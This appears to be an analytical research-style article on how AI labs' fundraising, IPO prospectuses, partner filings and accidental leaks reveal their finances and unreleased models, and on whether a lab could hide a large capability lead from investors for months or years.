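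Anthropic may have expected the new model to be so capable that Anthropic's existing security would be inadequate. That would fit its published policy of tying the pace of development to its safety measures. It may instead have found a flaw in its defenses or learned of a new threat, in which case the delay would not suggest anything unusual about the model.

Delays like this one can make release forecasts based on chip deliveries too early. Even someone who knew exactly when Anthropic's chips would be ready would have predicted that training would start at least a month before it did.

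### Did Anthropic play down the danger?

Anthropic's warnings take up about 94 pages, and Nolan described them as perhaps the wildest that any company has published before a listing. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a single catastrophe.

Mowshowitz found the same document too mild. He thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated aligning AI mostly as an ordinary technical problem. In his view, Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which a reader would not expect from the standard wording of a risk factor.

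Lawyers write these documents to limit liability, which explains some of the flat tone. After an accident, a lawyer for the victims could quote a vivid or precise warning as proof that the company knew the danger. But fear of lawsuits from investors usually makes a prospectus gloomier than the company's other statements. If Anthropic's is more cheerful, the wish to attract ordinary investors is a better explanation.

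Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic understated how much it would sacrifice for safety. The delayed training run is at least partial evidence against this, because Anthropic disclosed it and warned that such measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. Still, Amodei's public estimates probably show what the company's leaders believe about AI better than the prospectus they signed does.

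### What SpaceX's prospectus revealed about Anthropic

Anthropic had no duty to publish its contracts before its own prospectus came out, but SpaceX had to describe the two companies' computing agreement when it went public. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that the agreement covered two data center clusters and ran until May 2029. The price was $1.25 billion a month, or $45 billion over three years, which explains the figure in InterCapital's list.

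An outsider could use the price to estimate the capacity. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $1.25 billion a month pays for about 685,000 chips running constantly, which would use nearly one gigawatt if each needs 1.4 kilowatts. At $4 per chip-hour, which may be more realistic for newer chips, it pays for about 430,000 chips using 0.6 gigawatts. Either amount would be a large addition to the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI thought Anthropic had in 2025.

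Larger deals can be harder to see. Cape Fear Advisors points out that neither of Anthropic's two biggest agreements, with Google and Amazon, had its own line in those companies' filings. Google included its deal in a total of hundreds of billions of dollars in future cloud sales, and Amazon referred to an "amended commercial arrangement".

A listed company has to single out a contract only if it matters to its shareholders. A customer paying $15 billion a year matters more to SpaceX than to Google. A lab that wanted to keep its plans quiet would therefore do better to rent from the largest cloud companies, though these are also the suppliers most able to use what they learn.

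### Estimating a lab's losses from its partner's accounts

An investor's accounts can reveal a private lab's losses. A company that owns roughly 20% to 50% of another usually has to include its share of the other's profit or loss in its own results. Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI is within this range. Readers can then estimate the lab's total loss:

lab's loss = investor's share of the loss ÷ investor's stake

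Suppose an investor with a 27% stake in a lab reports that the stake reduced the investor's quarterly profit by $3 billion. The lab's loss would be about $11.1 billion. But if the investor owned 33% for most of the quarter and sold part of its stake near the end, the loss would be closer to $9.1 billion.

Tax adds more uncertainty because losses can reduce an investor's tax bill. A $3 billion fall in profit after tax may therefore represent a larger loss before tax. At a tax rate of 21%, the investor's share of the loss before tax would be $3.8 billion.

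| Investor's stake | Lab's loss if the $3bn is before tax | Lab's loss if the $3bn is after 21% tax |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | $11.1bn | $14.1bn |
| 33% | $9.1bn | $11.5bn |

The highest estimate is 55% above the lowest, although the investor reported the same number each time. A reader can narrow the range by finding the pre-tax figure and the date the stake changed. The method also fails if the investor's share of losses differs from its share of ownership, or if earlier losses have reduced the recorded value of its investment to zero.

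Even an exact figure for a company's net loss would be a poor measure of spending on AI, because the loss can consist largely of accounting charges, as OpenAI's did in 2025.

This method doesn't work for Amazon and Anthropic. Amazon has agreed to hold no more than 12% of Anthropic, and it reports gains when Anthropic's valuation rises. Those gains reflect what investors will pay for the shares, and Anthropic can lose money in the same quarter without Amazon reporting any of the loss.

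## Raising billions while saying little

Anthropic had to publish hundreds of pages about itself before it could sell shares to the public. Other labs have raised billions of dollars without publishing accounts, and one did so without releasing anything. Their founders were famous, so these cases give some idea of how much money a reputation can raise.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. Its only planned product is a safe superintelligence, an AI that could do anything a person can and would not endanger people. According to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of about $5 billion, when it had ten employees.

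In February 2025, Fortune (2025) could report little about SSI beyond its stated aim. Two months later, the company raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, more than six times its first. It had released nothing in between that could explain the increase. It may have shown investors results privately, but the *Wall Street Journal*, as relayed by IT之家, attributed the valuation to Sutskever's reputation. He had helped create OpenAI's GPT models and AlexNet, an image recognition system that set off much of modern AI research.

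Before Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026, it obtained "rare access" to the company's closely guarded work, according to their joint announcement (NVIDIA, 2026). Neither company disclosed the sum, but eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) puts it at $5 billion. SSI said its research was now "worth scaling", so it would use the investment to increase its compute tenfold within a year, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

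Nvidia's decision to invest is some evidence that the research is promising, since its engineers could judge what they saw. But Nvidia also gained a customer that had mostly used Google's chips, so it could expect to earn back part of its investment through sales, as Amazon could with OpenAI.

These three investments total $8 billion, although published totals differ. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites PitchBook data that put SSI's fundraising at $7 billion before Nvidia's latest investment. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion as the total including that investment.

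Globes reported in August that SSI's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. One of them, Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides, had said publicly that SSI would launch a model that month. Rumors followed that SSI had built a model that keeps learning after its training ends. But SSI had not released a model by November 25, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. SSI may have changed its plans, or Baker may have been wrong about them. Either way, outsiders who trusted this shareholder's account would have been misled about the timing.

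FutureSearch gives a 40% chance that SSI will still have released nothing by the end of 2028. But it expects SSI to be valued at around $35 billion at the end of 2027, so it does not expect investors to penalize the company much for its silence.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. The company raised $2 billion that year in its seed round, the first funding round, at a valuation above $10 billion, according to *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, a DoNews brief written by a language model. The company did not release its first AI model until July 2026, so the seed investors must have relied heavily on what they knew about Murati and her staff.

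Thinking Machines has since become more open. *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the company's first model, whose weights anyone can download. Investors can test such a model without the lab's help, which makes it unusually good evidence of the lab's progress, but rivals can study it just as easily.

By September, the lab wanted to raise at least $1 billion more at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reported that the lab was soon discussing $5 billion to $6 billion, with about half coming from Nvidia. In November the lab was seeking $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, and DoNews reported that earlier talks at $50 billion had collapsed. The lab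 announced a second model on the day that news of the round came out, much as public companies tend to sell shares just after reporting earnings.

Стаценко reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of the team had left by then, some for Meta. A lab that raises money on the strength of its staff loses part of what investors paid for when those people leave. The departures may have contributed to the lower price, although it was still about four times the seed-round valuation.

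Thinking Machines will soon need much more than $5 billion. When Nvidia made an earlier investment in the lab in March 2026, it announced that the lab would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia systems, starting early in 2027. At the price SpaceX charges Anthropic, a gigawatt costs at least $15 billion a year, so $5 billion would pay for no more than four months once all the systems were running. Thinking Machines would then need either large revenues or more money from investors than anyone has yet raised on reputation.

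### DeepSeek

For most of its history, the Chinese lab DeepSeek did not have to persuade outside investors, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. It explained little about its finances, which is consistent with Arrow's argument. In 2026, however, it reportedly planned to raise more than $7 billion from outsiders.

DeepSeek said nothing about its second round, but official records showed who had invested. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* found the investors' names in November in the registration of a partnership set up to hold the shares. They included the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL, two state-owned telecommunications companies and several investment firms. An American lab's Form D would not have listed its investors.

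DeepSeek is secretive mainly about money. It lets anyone download its models and has published detailed papers on how it trained them, so investors could judge its technical work better than that of most American labs. Several of the new investors could also use the models in their own products, which gives them a reason to invest that doesn't depend on DeepSeek's accounts.

### OpenAI's autumn round

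OpenAI gave investors far more information than SSI did, but struggled much more to reach its fundraising target. In late October 2026 it cut the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, and then the target from $30 billion to about $20 billion, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). Some investors had reduced their commitments. Only the first $11 billion had arrived by early November, and the round was still open at the start of December.

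Investors were frustrated that OpenAI's finances were so opaque, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Landymore. An adviser to wealthy people said none of their clients were interested in the funding round. The people complaining were unnamed, and some may have wanted a lower price.

The lack of published accounts can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI hadn't published any in March either, when it raised $122 billion. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of that, leaving $12 billion from everyone else, close to the $11 billion that arrived in November. The bigger change from March was that no investor was reported to be committing tens of billions. The largest backers were likely to come from the United Arab Emirates, and the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity there.

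OpenAI had lowered its September revenue figure by nearly $20 billion, which gave investors a new reason to distrust the figures they did get and made the company's valuation look more expensive. The table divides each valuation by annualized revenue, using September revenue for OpenAI and the third-quarter average for Anthropic.

| Valuation | Cloud partners' share of sales left out | Cloud partners' share included |
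|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first target, $1.4tn | 28 times revenue | 20 times |
| OpenAI, reduced, $1.25tn | 25 times | 18 times |
| Anthropic at its listing, $1.5tn | 24 times | 22 times |

An investor who had accepted a valuation of 20 times revenue based on the first figure would, at the same multiple, have valued OpenAI at only $1 trillion based on the second. The company's 11% price cut offset less than half of that drop.

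OpenAI's reduced price was similar to Anthropic's by either method, but Anthropic was growing much faster. Deutscher reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen by 77% in a year, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen twelvefold. OpenAI also had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, about 24 times Anthropic's. At that rate, $11 billion would cover less than three months of operating losses, although the cash would last longer. Even an investor with complete accounts for both companies could reasonably have preferred Anthropic.

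The fall in AI shares is a weaker explanation. By October 30, the Nasdaq was 7.8% below its record close of October 6. *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) described investors as worried about the industry's debts and its path to profit. But Anthropic raised $81.3 billion less than three weeks later, when the market was still weak. OpenAI may also have contributed to the fall. According to an article that Deutscher links to, AI shares dropped on October 8 in response to the report of OpenAI's lower revenue figure.

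Anthropic's listing competed directly with the round. An investor in both companies told the *Financial Times* that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI." The two companies draw on similar investors, and OpenAI had hoped to finish first. Anthropic's prospectus came out four days before OpenAI's deadline for commitments, so investors could compare OpenAI, which had not published its accounts, with a company that had. They could also expect to sell Anthropic's shares on an exchange, while OpenAI did not plan to list until 2027.

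However, Anthropic's value remained uncertain even with better documents. Several of its investors reportedly thought a valuation of $1.5 trillion was unrealistic, and one suggested a figure closer to $1 trillion. OpenAI had cut its price before the prospectus became public, so the prospectus can help explain only the later cut in the amount.

OpenAI's losses and slower growth were probably the main reasons it fell short, and its opacity made them harder for investors to accept. An investor can accept a large loss if the accounts show when it is likely to shrink. OpenAI's planned listing should partly test this, because the company will have to publish those accounts. If investors then accept a similar multiple of revenue while its growth and losses are much the same, opacity was probably a larger problem than it now appears.

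### How far can a reputation go?

These cases fit the idea that a reputation can replace evidence for a few billion dollars, but not for tens of billions every year.

| Lab | Sum raised or sought | Revenue | What investors could see | What made up for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | About $8bn since 2024 | None | Unpublished research, in Nvidia's case | Sutskever's record |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2bn in 2025; $5bn sought in 2026 | Not public | No model of its own in 2025; downloadable models in 2026 | Murati's record and her team |
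| DeepSeek | More than $7bn reportedly planned in 2026 | Not public | Downloadable models and technical papers | Years of funding from its founder |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | $11bn by November 6, of $30bn first sought | About $50bn a year | Models on sale and selected financial figures | Its earlier growth and large customer base |

Investors put in only part of the total on reputation alone. Nvidia examined SSI's research before investing $5 billion, which leaves SSI's first $3 billion and Thinking Machines' $2 billion seed round as money invested on reputation. Even those investors may have seen more than the press reported.

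SSI's valuation may matter more than the amount it raised. Suppose SSI will either become worth $1.5 trillion, like Anthropic at its listing, or fail completely. A valuation of $32 billion is then fair if SSI's chance of success is about 2%. If later rounds halve investors' stake and they want a 15% annual return over five years, the chance has to be about 9%, and a founder's record might persuade an investor that it is.

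At OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion, the same bet on reaching $1.5 trillion would need an 83% chance of success just to break even on average, assuming OpenAI sold no more shares. An investor would need to see sales and costs to be that confident, or would have to expect OpenAI to become worth far more than $1.5 trillion. The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia invested in SSI and also planned to join OpenAI's autumn round, so investors who accept little information from one lab may still want accounts from another.

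A larger sum also requires different investors. A few venture capital firms can each afford to lose several hundred million dollars on a famous founder. A lab that needs tens of billions every year has to attract either suppliers that expect to earn some of the money back or large institutions, whose managers probably find it harder to justify investing without financial accounts.

But four labs are too few to show how much a lab can raise while saying little, and no lab is known to have sought tens of billions while saying as little as SSI. OpenAI's round isn't comparable, because OpenAI had products, revenue and a much higher valuation. SSI may not have needed more money, since it had only about 50 employees. The cases also make silence look more effective than it is, because well-known founders who refused to answer questions and raised nothing would rarely make the news.

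The investors who complained about OpenAI wanted clearer finances. They could already try its latest models, and none is reported to have asked for test results from an unreleased one. Nvidia is the only investor in these cases known to have studied unpublished research before investing. It was investing in SSI, which had no sales to study instead.

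## Whether a company could hide a large lead from its investors

If investors rarely ask to see unreleased models, a lab might be able to keep an exceptional one to itself. A simple argument suggests that it couldn't:

1. A lab must keep raising outside money to hold a lead.
2. Investors will not pay without evidence of the lead.
3. What investors learn reaches rivals and governments.
4. A large lead therefore cannot stay secret for long.

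Much of this is already in Bhattacharya and Ritter's model.

Even if every premise of the argument is true, a lab could still keep a model secret for months, because it doesn't need to show investors its progress until it next asks them for money. Anthropic announced funding rounds in February and May 2026 and priced its IPO in November, so it could have hidden a model for three and a half months after the February round, or for almost six months after the May round.

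### Does a leading lab need new money?

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. If costs keep growing at that rate, a lab that spends $1 billion on a training run today would need about $12 billion to keep pace two years later, which few young companies can pay for from sales.

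Anthropic has enough cash to hide a large lead from its investors, at least for a while. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used up only about $10 billion of its investors' money. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Even if customers paid it nothing, the $131 billion would cover the first year and a half of its purchase and lease obligations, ignoring salaries and other costs.

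Anthropic went ahead with its IPO even though it could have waited, so it probably expects to need the money to meet its $900.9 billion in obligations. It could therefore do without new investors for a year or so, but probably not for five.

Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta can pay for AI from advertising profits. They publish quarterly accounts but don't have to persuade anyone to buy new shares, so the argument that fundraising would reveal a lead does not apply to their unreleased models. It did not apply to DeepSeek either while its founder's hedge fund was funding it.

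A lab might also need less money just when its lead was largest. If AI systems that improve AI could make progress accelerate even with a fixed amount of compute, a lab could widen its lead using the chips it already had. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats whether such acceleration is possible as the key question, and recent evidence about Anthropic as a moderate reason to expect it.

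More chips would probably still help. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labor and compute for experiments matter about equally in finding better training methods:

rate of improvement ∝ √(labor × compute for experiments)

To double its rate of improvement, a lab with fixed compute needs AI to multiply its researchers' labor by four, but only by two if the lab also doubles its compute. So a lab with excellent internal models would still have a reason to raise money for compute, but it could choose when.

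### Is revenue enough evidence?

Anthropic's February 2026 funding round is a good test of what investors need to see, because the company was almost certainly training Claude Mythos when it announced the round on February 12. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs during training suggested the model would be very capable. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour safety review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use an early version widely on February 24.

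In that announcement, Anthropic wrote about its customers and a model it had already released. More than 500 customers were spending over $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years before, and annualized revenue from its coding tool, Claude Code, had passed $2.5 billion. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and one of the two lead investors, praised the company's "visionary leadership team and technical depth". Neither Anthropic nor GIC mentioned an unreleased model.

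Anthropic may have told its lead investors more in private, but there is no public evidence that it did. The closest thing to such evidence comes from Point Nine, a venture capital firm that invested after Anthropic bought one of its portfolio companies in early 2026. Point Nine's *Why We Invested in Anthropic* cites Anthropic's revenue growth, developers switching to Claude, and the firm's own experience with the released models. It also mentions "rumors about a much more capable model in the pipeline", which turned out to be Mythos.

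An investor that Anthropic had briefed would probably not have written about rumors, although it might have used the word to keep the briefing confidential. Point Nine usually backs much younger companies, and GIC may have learned more. Still, the rumors suggest some investors had heard about Mythos without an official briefing.

Keeping quiet about Mythos would not have cost Anthropic's owners much. Suppose the news would have raised investors' valuation of the company by a quarter. By the formula in the earlier example, silence in a $30 billion round would have cost the existing owners $7.5 billion, less than 2% of what their shares were worth. A lab might willingly accept that loss to keep its rivals unaware for a few months.

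Mythos was public by the May round, but investors did not obviously pay extra for it. The pre-money valuation was 25 times annualized revenue in February and only 19 times in May. Investors usually pay a lower multiple for a company that has more than tripled its sales, so Mythos may still have supported the price. They also had reason to expect sales from it. *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on the day Anthropic announced the round, it promised to release models of Mythos's class to all customers "in the coming weeks." But revenue growth alone is more than enough to explain the higher valuation.

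The IPO is further evidence that investors will buy shares without seeing the best information about a company's progress. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, the study found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The public version of the study, which came out on November 5, omitted most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative. Less than two weeks later, investors bought $81.3 billion of shares.

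Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much to its research. Cotra thought the company had already crossed that threshold. Even a lab that shared everything it knew could not tell investors exactly how far ahead it was, because it would also need to know what its rivals had not released.

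Revenue alone stops satisfying investors if a lab holds its best model back for too long. Mowshowitz partly blamed Anthropic's slower third quarter on the models it was selling. Users disliked several versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. A lab in that position has to release something better, describe what it is holding back, or accept a lower share price.

A careful lab could hide a large lead from its investors by always releasing a model only slightly better than its rivals'. Investors would then see healthy sales and what looked like a modest lead.

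### How Mythos became known

The public learned of Mythos on March 26, 30 days after Anthropic's staff began using it widely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, traced the discovery to the software behind the company's blog, which made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. The close to 3,000 unpublished files exposed this way included a draft announcement in which Anthropic called Mythos "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" and warned that it was far ahead of other models in cybersecurity. When *Fortune* asked, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model.

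Some customers already knew about Mythos because Anthropic was testing it with a small group of them. The files also described a retreat at an English manor where the heads of large European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities. Trying to win big customers may therefore spread more knowledge about unreleased models than raising money does.

Anthropic gave Mythos to outside testers, including government organizations, before it published test results on April 7, so governments did not need to learn about the model from investors. The company's most recent risk report had covered nothing more capable than Opus 4.6, so anyone who relied on its regular safety publications would not have known about Mythos until April 7.

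Secrecy became harder once Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to the model. A security executive told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies could probably use it, which made a leak nearly inevitable. An unauthorized group had already gained access, reportedly through one of Anthropic's outside vendors.

Accidents like the one with the blog are fairly common. Within days, Anthropic also exposed the source code of Claude Code, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI reportedly made a similar mistake when an internal menu in Codex briefly showed some customers GPT-5.5 and other unreleased models (Value the Markets, *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*).

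| Unreleased model | How the public learned of it | When |
|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic model as capable as ChatGPT | An engineer at the company mentioned it | 2023, at least seven months after Anthropic built it |
| Claude Mythos | Anthropic left files open on the internet | 30 days after wide internal use began |
| GPT-5.5 and other OpenAI models | OpenAI showed them in a menu by mistake | Before their release |
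| An OpenAI model newer than GPT-6.2 | OpenAI included it in a chart | November 2026 |

None of these disclosures is known to have come from an investor, although investors have often leaked revenue figures and forecasts. The most likely reason is that investors had the financial figures but few had technical results. If labs began showing unreleased models to dozens of investors, technical results might leak just as easily.

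The record can't show how often secrecy succeeds. A successfully hidden model would not be in the table, and a rival that learned something from a shared investor would have no reason to announce it.

### Anthropic's essay on AI that builds AI

Labs sometimes publish technical information that no investor is known to have demanded. On June 4, 2026, three days after announcing its confidential draft filing, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, they wrote that Claude produced more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

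This was more precise than the vague wording of the prospectus, and anyone could read it almost five months earlier, without being an investor.

But the amount of code is a poor measure of progress. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast. The two figures are compatible if Cotra's model is roughly right, because much faster programming does not provide more chips for experiments. She estimated that AI might have to make researchers about ten times as fast to double overall progress.

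Favaro and Clark warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors, which could make them harder to control. They supported a pause in AI development, but only if several leading labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Some observers suspected that the essay was meant to create excitement before the IPO. Critics also had a reason to doubt Anthropic's commitment to pausing, because in February it had dropped its promise never to train a model without first guaranteeing that its safety measures were adequate.

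### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published more technical detail. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released measurements of the company's models on November 22, while OpenAI was still trying to complete its autumn round. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, reported pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads the text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability for each possible next token. The loss is

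loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

where N is the number of tokens. A perfect model would have a loss of zero. OpenAI calls this measure log-perplexity and calculated it on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column below converts them into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token, assuming that OpenAI used the formula above.

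| Model or milestone | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR used the data to calculate how quickly OpenAI was improving, fitting two straight lines to the released models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. METR left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the calculation.

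A rival could estimate from these figures that OpenAI would get from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range in about five to six months at the newer rate, or about three years at the older rate. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

The acceleration may be less surprising than it looks. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that public information already explained most of it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI was catching up on delayed progress, so the fast rate need not continue.

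The measurements may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI's sample was small and that the company may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worried that the shape of the curve was an artifact. Broader capability indexes show no matching acceleration. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from producing more text before answering.

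Mowshowitz pointed out that pretraining had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion and then $40 billion during that time. Its investors either did not know how little pretraining had improved or did not mind, because later stages of training were improving the company's products.

A lab could publish its pretraining loss and still hide a large lead. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If those scores are on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, the 22-point gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

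### Why the timing proves little

OpenAI and Anthropic raise money so often that almost anything they publish will coincide with fundraising. OpenAI's autumn round stayed open for months, and any post during that time would have looked suspicious. Anthropic was preparing its IPO from at least June to November.

Anthropic also released similar data when it was not selling shares. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, more than two weeks after Anthropic priced its IPO. He wrote that labs rarely share such data and that he was "responding in kind" to Pachocki. Mowshowitz had publicly urged Anthropic to do so four days earlier. As with Grossman's apple sellers, silence looks worse once someone else has disclosed, but here the pressure came from rivals and commentators.

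Pachocki's stated reason was that the industry urgently needed shared safety measures. He proposed that labs agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The post also reported three nearly flat years of pretraining, which would be odd to include if the only aim were to impress investors.

On the other hand, OpenAI published the record after a year of rapid improvement, not while it was flat. By then, its sales had stalled and some investors had cut their commitments. A company that discloses only good news would have done the same. But fast progress also makes safety more urgent, so a company motivated by safety would have published at the same time, and a company can have both motives.

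It would be more revealing to know whether OpenAI showed investors the figures before publishing them, and whether it will keep publishing them if progress slows. An unflattering update would be much better evidence of a safety motive than the first release was.

### When a lead could stay hidden

The original argument supports only the weaker conclusion that a lab that depends on outside money will find it hard to hide a large lead for years, though it could hide one for months. Investors are unlikely to be the first to expose the lead. So far, employees, customers, outside testers and careless handling of files have posed a greater risk of exposure.

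A lab would have the best chance of hiding a lead if it had enough cash to postpone its next round and sold models good enough to keep customers. It would also have to keep its best model away from customers and outside testers, and probably from most of its own staff. The hidden model would then bring in no revenue, and it would speed up less research because few people could use it.

A lead would be harder to hide if it came from buying far more chips, because the chips would show up in suppliers' accounts and in electricity use. A lab that found a better training method could spend the same as before, so investors would see nothing unusual in its budget.

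The lab would then have to use the model discreetly. It could use the model to improve its training methods, but publishing a famous mathematical proof or suddenly releasing a run of excellent products would invite questions. It would also have to give up the publicity the model could bring. In April, Nolan (2026) wrote that Anthropic was in "an enviable position" before its IPO because it led on capability and was popular with the security customers it wanted. Outsiders would not have thought so if Anthropic had kept Mythos secret.

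A few months of secrecy can hide a bigger lead when progress is fast. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, a lab that releases its models six months late hides a gain of about 7 points. With the same delay, a lab improving twice as fast would hide 14 points, a full year of progress at the usual rate, and it could do so between two funding rounds. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, as Cotra thinks it may, the lead a lab could hide between rounds would keep growing.
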